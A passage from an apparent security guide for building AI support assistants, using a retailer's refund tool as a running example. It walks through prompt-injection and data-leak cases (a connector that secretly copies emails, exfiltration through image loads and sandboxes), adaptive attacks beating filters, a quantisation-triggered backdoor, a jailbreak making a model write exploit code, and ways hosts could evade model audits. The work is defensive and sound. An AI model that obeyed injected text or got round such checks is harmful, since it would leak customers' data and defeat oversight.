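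The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Koi Security, which discovered the change, counted about 1,500 downloads a week. If the retailer had used the connector for order confirmations and password resets, the developer would have received copies of them all.

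No defence inside the model could have helped, because the connector added the extra recipient after the model had finished. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one. The remedies are the same as for any other package, such as pinning the version. Waiting three days after the release would not have been enough, because Koi Security's report came about a week after it. The retailer could have called Postmark's own API, or compared the recipients in Postmark's sending records with its intended recipients.

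### Filters and trained resistance

Many builders start by trying to make the model ignore hostile text. Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and classifiers that look for injections. In the original experiments by Hines and colleagues (2024), spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

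Those experiments used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, including spotlighting, several filters and models trained to resist injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

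The researchers had many attempts and a lot of computing power. An attacker who sends email to a stranger's Copilot gets less feedback, but can buy the same product, practise on a private account until something works, and then send the finished email. The results of Nasr and colleagues therefore show what a determined attacker could do better than the original tests did, though the original tests may describe careless mass attacks fairly well.

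Model developers have used training to make models more resistant to injection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which the model did better than its main competitors. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so the model seems to have been firmly resistant in some situations and weak in others. Newer models may do better, but ReLeak shows that a filtered product from a large company was still open to injection in the summer of 2026.

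The tests also leave out attacks that build up across several sessions, for example through an assistant's stored memory. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for them. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. A retailer that lets its assistant remember earlier chats should store fixed facts, such as a preferred delivery day, instead of free text.

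Filters and resistant models are still worth using because they stop simple attacks, and builders usually get trained resistance without extra work by choosing a newer model. But a defence that fails once in 20 attempts does not justify giving an assistant access to every customer's records. Microsoft advises builders to design as if some injections will succeed.

### Keeping private data, outside text and exits apart

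An attack like EchoLeak fails if any part of Willison's combination is missing. In October 2025, Meta turned this into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should do at most two of the following within one session: read untrusted text, access private data, and change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should have a person supervising it.

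The builder of an office assistant can apply the rule to each question. If an employee asks how to book leave, the assistant searches only internal documents. If the employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the assistant reads that email and no internal files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend this as the default and expect it would have stopped the attack, because a question about leave would never have retrieved an outsider's email.

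The drawback is that the assistant can no longer answer some of the most useful questions. An employee who wants to compare a supplier's new offer with the company's confidential budget needs the assistant to use outside text and private data together. The builder can allow this on request, but should then block the ways data could leave during that session by removing links and images from the answer and turning off tools that send anything.

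This rule has the advantage that nobody has to recognise an attack, but it depends on the builder knowing every way data can leave the system. Copilot's designers did not intend image previews or saved documents to send data to strangers.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A builder can sometimes keep all three abilities by dividing the work between components. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Suppose a retailer's employee tells an assistant, "Send the warehouse the collection time from the courier's latest email."

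1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the courier's latest email, extracts a time from it, and sends that time to the warehouse.
2. A reading model receives the email. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case a time.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks the builder's rules before every tool call.

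If the courier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the reading model may try to follow it. But that model has no tool for sending anything, and the planning model fixed the steps before any component read the email. The attacker can still supply a false collection time, because the design protects the choice of actions but cannot ensure that the email is accurate.

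Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. With its security guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The drop of seven percentage points seems modest for a guarantee that does not depend on the model resisting an attack, but it falls mainly on tasks whose steps depend on the content of the text the agent reads. An employee could not ask such an agent to "do whatever this email asks", because the planning model does not read the email and so could not plan the steps.

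CaMeL's third step is a form of data-origin tracking, which builders can also use with a more ordinary agent. Each piece of text carries a label that shows whether it came from a trusted source, and anything the agent derives from untrusted text is also labeled untrusted. Microsoft (2026) added a system of this kind, called FIDES, to its tools for building agents. In its example, an agent reads a problem report that a stranger posted on a public site. If the report leads the agent to try to write a file, the software blocks the action or asks a person to approve it.

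Microsoft argues that defensive prompts only make known attacks less likely to work, while FIDES enforces a rule in code. But once an agent has read one untrusted email, the untrusted label spreads to everything it does next, because any of it may depend on that email, and the software may ask for approval at every step. Having a separate component read outside text and return only a time or a number keeps most of the session free of the label.

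### Asking a person before risky actions

Microsoft's guidance treats human approval as the last line of defence. Approval works best when the action is rare and the person can judge it quickly. The software should show the recipient and amount directly from the tool call, because a summary written by the model may repeat false details supplied by the attacker.

People get used to approving requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove that people were careless, but it does mean that a malicious request would arrive among many that deserved approval. The retailer's refund limit helps by keeping requests for staff approval rare enough for each to get some attention.

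An approval step would not have stopped EchoLeak in Copilot as Microsoft had designed it, because the data left when the browser loaded an image. Nobody had thought of loading an image as an action that needed approval.

### Restricting where data can go

Outbound restrictions stop data from leaving even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions. The Copilot attacks show where they tend to fail, and each failure suggests a rule for builders:

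- Display answers as plain text where possible. If the assistant needs links, let the application's code add them from a fixed list.
- Remove images and web code before the browser displays any part of the answer. SearchLeak worked because the cleaning came too late.
- List exact addresses instead of whole domains, and exclude any service that will fetch another address on request.
- If the assistant can run programs, block network access outside the sandbox as well as inside it. ReLeak got past Copilot's sandbox restrictions.
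- Apply the same rules to the files the assistant creates, since another program may open their links.

Reddy and Gujral made a table showing which step of the attack each of these measures should stop. They expect strict address lists to block the automatic leak, and labels on outside text to be insufficient on their own. They based this on the published attack and ran no experiments. EchoLeak also shows that a single exploitable address on the list can let data out.

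The retailer's support page needs few of Copilot's features. It can load images from its own product catalogue and nothing else, and customers are unlikely to miss what it leaves out.

### The refund tool with reading and acting separated

In the support assistant described so far, one model reads the customer's message and the order record, and the same model requests the refund. The gate on tool calls and a narrow payment token limit the damage if someone manipulates it. Separation goes further by keeping the refund tool away from any model that has read free text. The cracked-kettle request would then go through these steps:

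1. The application loads the logged-in customer's recent orders. It makes a numbered list of the items and leaves out free text such as gift messages.
2. The reading model receives the customer's message and the list. It has no tools. It fills in a form with the item number, one of five reasons (damaged, wrong item, missing, late or other), and whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or something else.
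3. Ordinary code checks the form. It discards any answer that is not on the list of allowed values.
4. The refund code applies the retailer's policy to the order record in the database. It never sees the customer's words.
5. The gate makes its usual checks and pays the $40.
6. The application fills in a prepared reply with the item and the amount.

Suppose the message also contains a fake notice from the retailer with instructions to refund every recent purchase to a new account. Even if the reading model follows these instructions, it can enter only one item on the form, which has no field for an account. At worst, it could name a different item from the same customer's orders or give a false reason. A dishonest customer could do the same, so the retailer still needs its usual fraud checks, such as asking for a photograph of expensive items.

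This design uses one model request for a simple refund, where the original used three, so it should also be cheaper. But it is less flexible. If a customer wants a new lid for the kettle and half the delivery charge back, the request does not fit the form and goes to staff. The retailer can estimate how often this will happen by testing the form on a few hundred old complaints before launch. If one message in ten doesn't fit, a shop with 1,000 requests a day will need staff to answer 100 of them. It can reduce that number by adding common requests to the form, as long as each new field still accepts only a short list of values.

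The messages sent to staff still contain the customer's original words. If they arrive as email and the staff use an assistant like Copilot, a hostile paragraph that could not affect the refund tool will reach a second assistant, which has access to the company's files. The retailer should keep these messages in a separate support system that the second assistant does not search.

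## Audits of hosted models: a different model behind the name, and changes without notice

Before launch, the retailer can test its reading model on old complaints and check that it handles hostile text. The results stay useful only while the host keeps serving the model the retailer tested. The model name in a reply doesn't prove which model answered, because the host supplies that name.

Asking a model to identify itself doesn't reliably show which model is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open-weight models about their identity. The models could often name their family and developer, but they correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about details such as size. They also usually claimed another identity when a hidden instruction told them to.

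### Why a host might serve a different model

Hosts serve something other than the model they name mainly to cut costs. One way is quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on fewer processors. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 gigabytes at eight bits and 35 at four. A host can save more by answering with a smaller model from the same family.

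Cai and colleagues add that a host may not intend to deceive. It might send requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded. It might also fine-tune the model (train it further), add its own hidden instructions, or make a mistake in the software that picks each word.

Some hosts openly sell compressed versions of models under names that include "Turbo" or "FP8". *Token Arena* (2026), a continuous comparison of hosted models, penalises a host only if the model's name is unchanged, the output is materially different, and the price page carries no notice. This standard is fair because builders who know that a model is compressed can test it and decide whether to use it.

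### Why safety tests may not carry over

Quantisation changes every weight slightly, including those that make a model refuse harmful requests. In one example from *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), a small Qwen model running at 16 bits refused to write a phishing email, but the four-bit version wrote the complete email without any retraining or jailbreak.

That model had only 1.5 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier experiments where compression sometimes made models refuse more often, and moderate four-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved their trustworthiness. A builder therefore cannot predict the effect and has to test the compressed version.

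An attacker can also exploit the difference. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Q-Misalign, which produces a model that behaves well at full precision and harmfully after quantisation. Someone could publish such a model, let it pass safety tests, and wait for hosts to quantise it.

The host might serve the retailer a reading model that follows instructions in hostile text more readily than the one the retailer tested. The retailer should therefore use the host's API to run the evaluations that the ETSI standard requires, because the published weights may differ from the model its customers use.

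### How model equality testing works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how a customer could check a host without its cooperation. Models choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies will give different replies to the same prompt. The test asks whether the endpoint's replies differ from a trusted copy's replies by more than that randomness explains. (An endpoint is one model at one host's address.)

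1. The auditor collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint.
2. The auditor collects the same number from a reference copy, such as the published weights running on a machine the auditor controls, with the same settings.
3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program combines these counts into a single distance between the two sets of replies.

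The distance is

D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(e, e′)] − 2E[k(r, e)]

where r and r′ are two reference replies, e and e′ are two endpoint replies, k is the number of matching positions, and E means the average over all such pairs. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose two replies from the reference model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the endpoint. If the endpoint runs the reference model, a reply from each should also match at about 12 positions, and D will be close to 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If such mixed pairs match at only nine positions on average, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

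To test whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the program mixes all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates D, repeating this 1,000 times. If only eight of the random splits produce a distance of 6 or more, the chance of such a result when both original sets of replies come from the same model is about 0.8%. An auditor who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm would flag the endpoint.

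In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test detected every swap to a model from a different family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. They flagged 11 of the 31, including every endpoint they tested at Perplexity. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would.

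An audit cost less than $1. The test shows only that the output differs, so some of the 11 hosts may have served the right weights with faulty settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. He and his co-authors disclosed this and did not share the results with any host before publication.

### Shadow APIs that sell famous models

The largest discrepancies come from the unofficial market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow" APIs. These services resell well-known models in countries where the developers do not offer them, without disclosing where the access comes from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

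The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services between September and December 2025. They used a fingerprinting program that sends a set of questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model but differed substantially from its official version.

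Zhang and colleagues tested the program on six endpoints they had set up with known models. The program wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 flags.

Not all of the 11 mismatches look like fraud. In four cases, the service's model matched a larger or newer one from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a dishonest seller would gain little from supplying a better model. In a fifth, it matched another version of the same DeepSeek model. The most worrying cases are the other six, where it matched a weaker model. Two services that sold GPT-5 appeared to answer with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official price.

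The right model can also perform badly. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions through them, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. A builder therefore needs to test the model's performance as well as its identity.

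Shadow versions scored lower than the official models for harmful answers in some tests and higher in others. Under an attack that disguises harmful requests by reversing their letters, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the shadow versions scored about 0.67. Under a different attack, GPT-5 mini's score rose only from 0.02 on the official API to 0.04 through one service. A builder who ran safety tests through one of these services and then moved to the official API could end up with a product less safe than the tests had indicated.

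The study left out established hosts and routers that disclose their suppliers, so its results do not describe them. The results suggest that builders should avoid shadow APIs even for testing. Paying more may not help, since the researchers found no link between price and loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a link.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

A host can change a model after passing an audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such changes that is cheap enough to run every hour. It uses log probabilities, which some APIs can return and which show how likely each of several possible next tokens was under the model. The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities.

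The numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because the host processes requests in varying groups and on different machines. The program therefore compared the average of the latest 24 readings with that of the previous 24. It reported a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 29 of 189 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks endpoints had nine in a combined 4.1 years of observation, while OpenAI endpoints had none in 6.9 years. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so a builder cannot assume that a model with published weights will stay the same at every host.

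Chauvin and colleagues could not confirm the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer their questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, so harmless software updates may account for many of the cases.

Hourly monitoring by this method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, the method requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

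*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a newer test that needs only ordinary replies. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a small change in the weights shifts the balance. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that works on ordinary replies. The researchers ran it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

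### An audit for less than five cents

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to make simple random choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models pick some answers more often than others, and the answers they favour differ from one model to another.

Suppose the official API picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and a router advertised as serving the same model picks it in 20 of 50. If both used the same model, the best estimate of how often it picks 7 would be the combined rate of 59% (620 of 1,050), so the router should have picked it about 30 times. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, shows that a gap at least this large would occur about 0.5% of the time if the models were the same. The full method combines the evidence from five questions with 50 replies each.

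The researchers tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models whose results they examined in detail, the method was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of up to 96 cents to collect the reference replies.

The test can also raise an alarm when the model is genuine, because a hidden system prompt or a different setting may change the outputs it produces most often. The retailer should therefore investigate an alarm by repeating the test, checking its own settings, running its security tests again and asking the host what has changed.

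Frequent testing also produces false alarms by chance. A weekly audit with a 5% false-alarm rate would give the retailer two or three a year even if the host never changed anything. At 1%, the retailer would get about one every two years, but each audit would need more replies to catch the same changes.

### How a host could defeat an audit

A dishonest host can send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tried this against model equality testing, using quantised copies of large Llama models. When the copy supplied 20% of the replies, the test did no better than chance. The auditor can respond by collecting more replies, and the host saves less the more often it uses the genuine model. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by how they use tools, found that a host had to serve the genuine model for a substantial share of requests to escape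 detection.

The host can also learn to recognise audit prompts, such as well-known exam questions or requests to pick a random number, and send them to the genuine model while using the cheap one for all other requests. This defeats any test with fixed, public prompts, however sensitive its statistics are.

The best answer is to make the audit look like ordinary work. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking coding-agent services, takes its test tasks from the same software projects as the customers' real requests. In its experiments, audits built this way were harder for a host to recognise and still separated honest services from dishonest ones. The retailer can write new complaints in the style of real ones, send them with its normal API key, and spread them through the day.

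A host can also withhold information by no longer returning log probabilities or by refusing to send one-token replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when used through OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues noticed because their monitoring requests began to fail. Such a limit may have ordinary commercial reasons, but it makes hourly checks more expensive.

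Attestation could establish which weights a host had loaded, if the host offered it. Without attestation, a passed audit is good evidence against a crude or complete substitution, but only weak evidence that a careful host isn't swapping the model on a small share of requests.

### Three faults that degraded Claude in 2025

Replies can also get worse when the host is trying to serve the right model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The company said that infrastructure errors had caused the problems and that it never lowers quality because of demand.

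| Fault | Began | Models | Effect | Fixed on Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Faulty server setting | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

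The routing fault first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again.

Anthropic said in its notice at the time, which Willison quoted, that "a small percentage" of requests were affected, but about 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Agents are more exposed to rare faults because they send so many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going wrong, a session of 100 requests would have a 55% chance of at least one bad reply. Sticky routing concentrated the errors among fewer users, who were affected more severely.

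The compiler error's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a different error, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. That error appeared only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

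### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users' complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing fault began. The first fix came 30 days after the fault began.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally tried changes on small groups of users first. It gives several reasons why these measures failed:

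- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still pass.
- The evaluations were noisy, which made a small decline hard to see.
- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict one another.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong.
- Nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change.

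The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also wants tools that help engineers investigate complaints without weakening users' privacy.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status page for the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had deployed mitigations for every cause. When the full account appeared five days later, the routing fix was still being rolled out to customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. A builder that uses a model through another company's cloud should check when a fix will reach that cloud.

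A builder's pre-launch tests would probably have missed the original routing fault too. Out of 1,140 test requests, about nine would have reached a wrong server, and Claude might have answered several of those correctly. The retailer is more likely to notice such faults if it monitors live traffic. Its form check would reject a reply with a stray Thai word in place of an item number, and a rise in rejected forms would show that something had changed. The check would not catch a reply that named the wrong item from the customer's orders.

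### Fixed snapshots instead of moving names

Hosts often offer a model under a general name that points to whichever version they currently prefer. A builder that uses this name gets the next version on the day the host switches, while one that requests a fixed snapshot can test the new version before moving to it.

The retailer should keep the snapshot's name in one configuration file and record in every trace the model name reported with the reply. It can then alert staff if the reported name changes. The retailer should also check the router, because a router that switches to a fallback model during busy periods can override the retailer's choice of model.

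A snapshot keeps the weights the same, but the software around them can still change. All three of Anthropic's faults arose in how it ran its models, so customers who had requested a particular version could still get bad replies. Snapshots protect customers from planned model updates, and regular audits and live monitoring can catch some of the unplanned changes.

### A test suite organised by risk

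A regression suite is a set of test cases that a builder reruns after every change to check whether anything has stopped working. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes one for hosted models, with three parts. A "production contract" states what the model must do, in measurable terms. The builder groups the test cases by risk and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" then blocks the new version if any group scores below its threshold.

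Separate scores matter because a new version can be better on average but worse at one important task. If the retailer combined all its cases into a single score, correct handling of 50 more delivery complaints could offset ten new failures on hostile messages. The retailer's contract might look like this.

| Group | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaints | A cracked kettle | At least 97% of forms correct |
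| Format | Any message | Every form contains only allowed values |
| Hostile text | A fake notice from the retailer about a new refund policy | The form names only the item the customer complained about |
| Private data | A request for a neighbour's order | No details of the order in the reply |
| Alarming but honest messages | "The kettle exploded and burnt my hand" | The model never refuses to help |

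The last group tests whether the model has become too cautious. A version that refuses anything involving an explosion would do well on hostile text but would also refuse to help a customer injured in one.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but some newer models failed to produce data in the required format. One wrapped its answers in extra fields, so a program that expected the old layout could not read them.

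Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security check. Chishti and colleagues suspect that the host silently changed the model. Chance is just as likely an explanation, since they ran each prompt only a few times and identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. They worked by hand through Claude's website, which does not show exact model versions. The trial shows that a small team can carry out the method, but it does not show how much harm the method prevents.

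They also cite a much-quoted 2023 result, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% in three months, and describe the drop as a change without a new version. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two openly different versions. The result is therefore a good argument for testing before an upgrade, but it provides little evidence about silent changes.

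### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the current snapshot gets 2% of ordinary complaints wrong, and the retailer wants to know if a new one gets 4% wrong. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of that size. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

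1. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, using unrounded values.
2. The second bracket is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.058.
3. The difference squared is 0.02² = 0.0004.
4. The result is 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases for each version.

Larger changes need far fewer cases.

| Failure rate rises from 2% to | Cases per version | Expected failures, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 76 and 115 |
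| 4% | 1,140 | 23 and 46 |
| 6% | 370 | 7 and 22 |
| 10% | 135 | 3 and 14 |

With 100 cases, the retailer would expect two failures from the old version and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. A suite of that size can reveal a serious breakdown but not a doubling of a small error rate.

At the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents per refund conversation, the model calls for 1,140 cases cost about $14. Most of the effort goes into collecting the cases and deciding the right answer for each. Running 114 cases ten times would not be equivalent, because it would measure the model's randomness on those 114 complaints but not how it handles other kinds of complaint. The retailer can use its old complaints, with names and addresses removed, and add a case whenever staff correct a mistake.

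Security cases need a different calculation because the target is zero failures. If a version passes all of n varied cases, its true failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 1,140 hostile messages would still be compatible with a failure rate of 0.26%, or about one in 380, and an attacker can send that many messages. The suite can rule out a version that has become much easier to fool, but the refund limits in the retailer's own code still have to stop the attacks that get through.

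### Trying a new version on a share of traffic

Test cases rarely cover everything customers write, so the retailer should introduce a new version gradually after it passes the suite. The retailer can first send the new version copies of real messages and compare its forms with the current version's, without acting on the new ones. This doubles the cost of the model calls for a few days but puts no refunds at risk.

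The retailer can then let the new version handle 10% of its 1,000 daily requests. It should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a complaint. At 100 requests a day, the new version will take more than 11 days to handle 1,140. A one-afternoon trial can catch a crash, but it is too short to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

During the trial, staff can compare how often each version fills in an invalid form, how often the gate refuses a refund, and how often customers ask for a person. The retailer should write down which events will end the trial immediately, such as a reply that reveals another customer's order. It should do this before the trial starts, when nobody is yet eager to finish the upgrade.

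*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents that need close control. When a host releases a new version, the builder suspends the agent, reruns the approval tests and restores the agent only if it passes. The riskiest kinds of agent get no exceptions. This rule seems excessive if the agent uses a snapshot, because the tested version keeps working while staff examine the new one. It makes more sense when an audit suggests that the host has already changed the model. The retailer would then move refunds to its contact form until the tests had run.

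Hosts could make these decisions easier. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that each release include test evidence, a list of changes and their expected effects, and a way to return to the previous version. According to Chishti and colleagues, hosts publish release notes but rarely say which tasks a new version does worse.

### Returning to the previous version

A rollback works only if the retailer restores everything from the old version. Developers often adjust the system prompt to suit a new model, and the old model may handle the adjusted prompt badly. The retailer should therefore store the snapshot's name, the prompt, the form and the model settings together as one numbered release. Staff can then return to an earlier release by changing one setting, and should practise this before they need it.

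If the host has changed the model under the same name, the retailer has no earlier version to restore. It can move to another host that serves the same open-weight model, or to a second model that has already passed the test suite. It should test either fallback regularly, because the fallback may also have changed since its last test.

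## Losing access to a hosted model: retirement, outages and export controls

A secure system also has to work when its users need it, and a builder that relies on a hosted model cannot guarantee that. The host may have an outage, retire the model or drop the builder as a customer. In June 2026, a government order cut off all users of a leading model three days after its release.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

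Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

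On 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

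The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running.

Buying the same model through another company did not preserve access. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request. IsDown, which collects hosts' status notices, listed the incident as "minor", so a builder should base its alerts on its own failed requests, regardless of how a status page labels the incident.

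On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from the order to its withdrawal, which Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds down to two weeks.

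*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Its legal basis was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The June letter treated access through an API as an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

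The same thing could happen again. In the letter of 26 June, the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change" (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could cut off projects in their countries (Martindale, 2026, *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). According to Mayer Brown, on a broad reading of the rules, a product that lets foreign customers use a controlled model's output could also need a licence.

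Because Fable 5 was only three days old, a cautious builder would have lost little. If the kitchenware retailer had been trying it on 10% of its traffic, the other 90% would still have been using the previous model. A builder that had moved all its traffic on the first day would have needed to switch back to the previous model quickly.

The model also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the users. A builder that had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to retest it in July and test Opus 4.8 as well.

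### Outages at the same host

Customers who went back to an older Claude model soon faced a partial outage. On 16 June, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed between 10:23 and 11:00 am Pacific time, and Opus 4.8 kept failing at that rate until 12:20 pm. These figures come from a machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026).

That night, Opus 4.8 had another 42 minutes of raised error rates, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The report gives no cause, so it is unclear whether customers leaving Fable 5 added to the load. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported that errors again affected several models and the API on 23 June. An older model from the same host is therefore a good replacement for a withdrawn model but a poor fallback during an outage.

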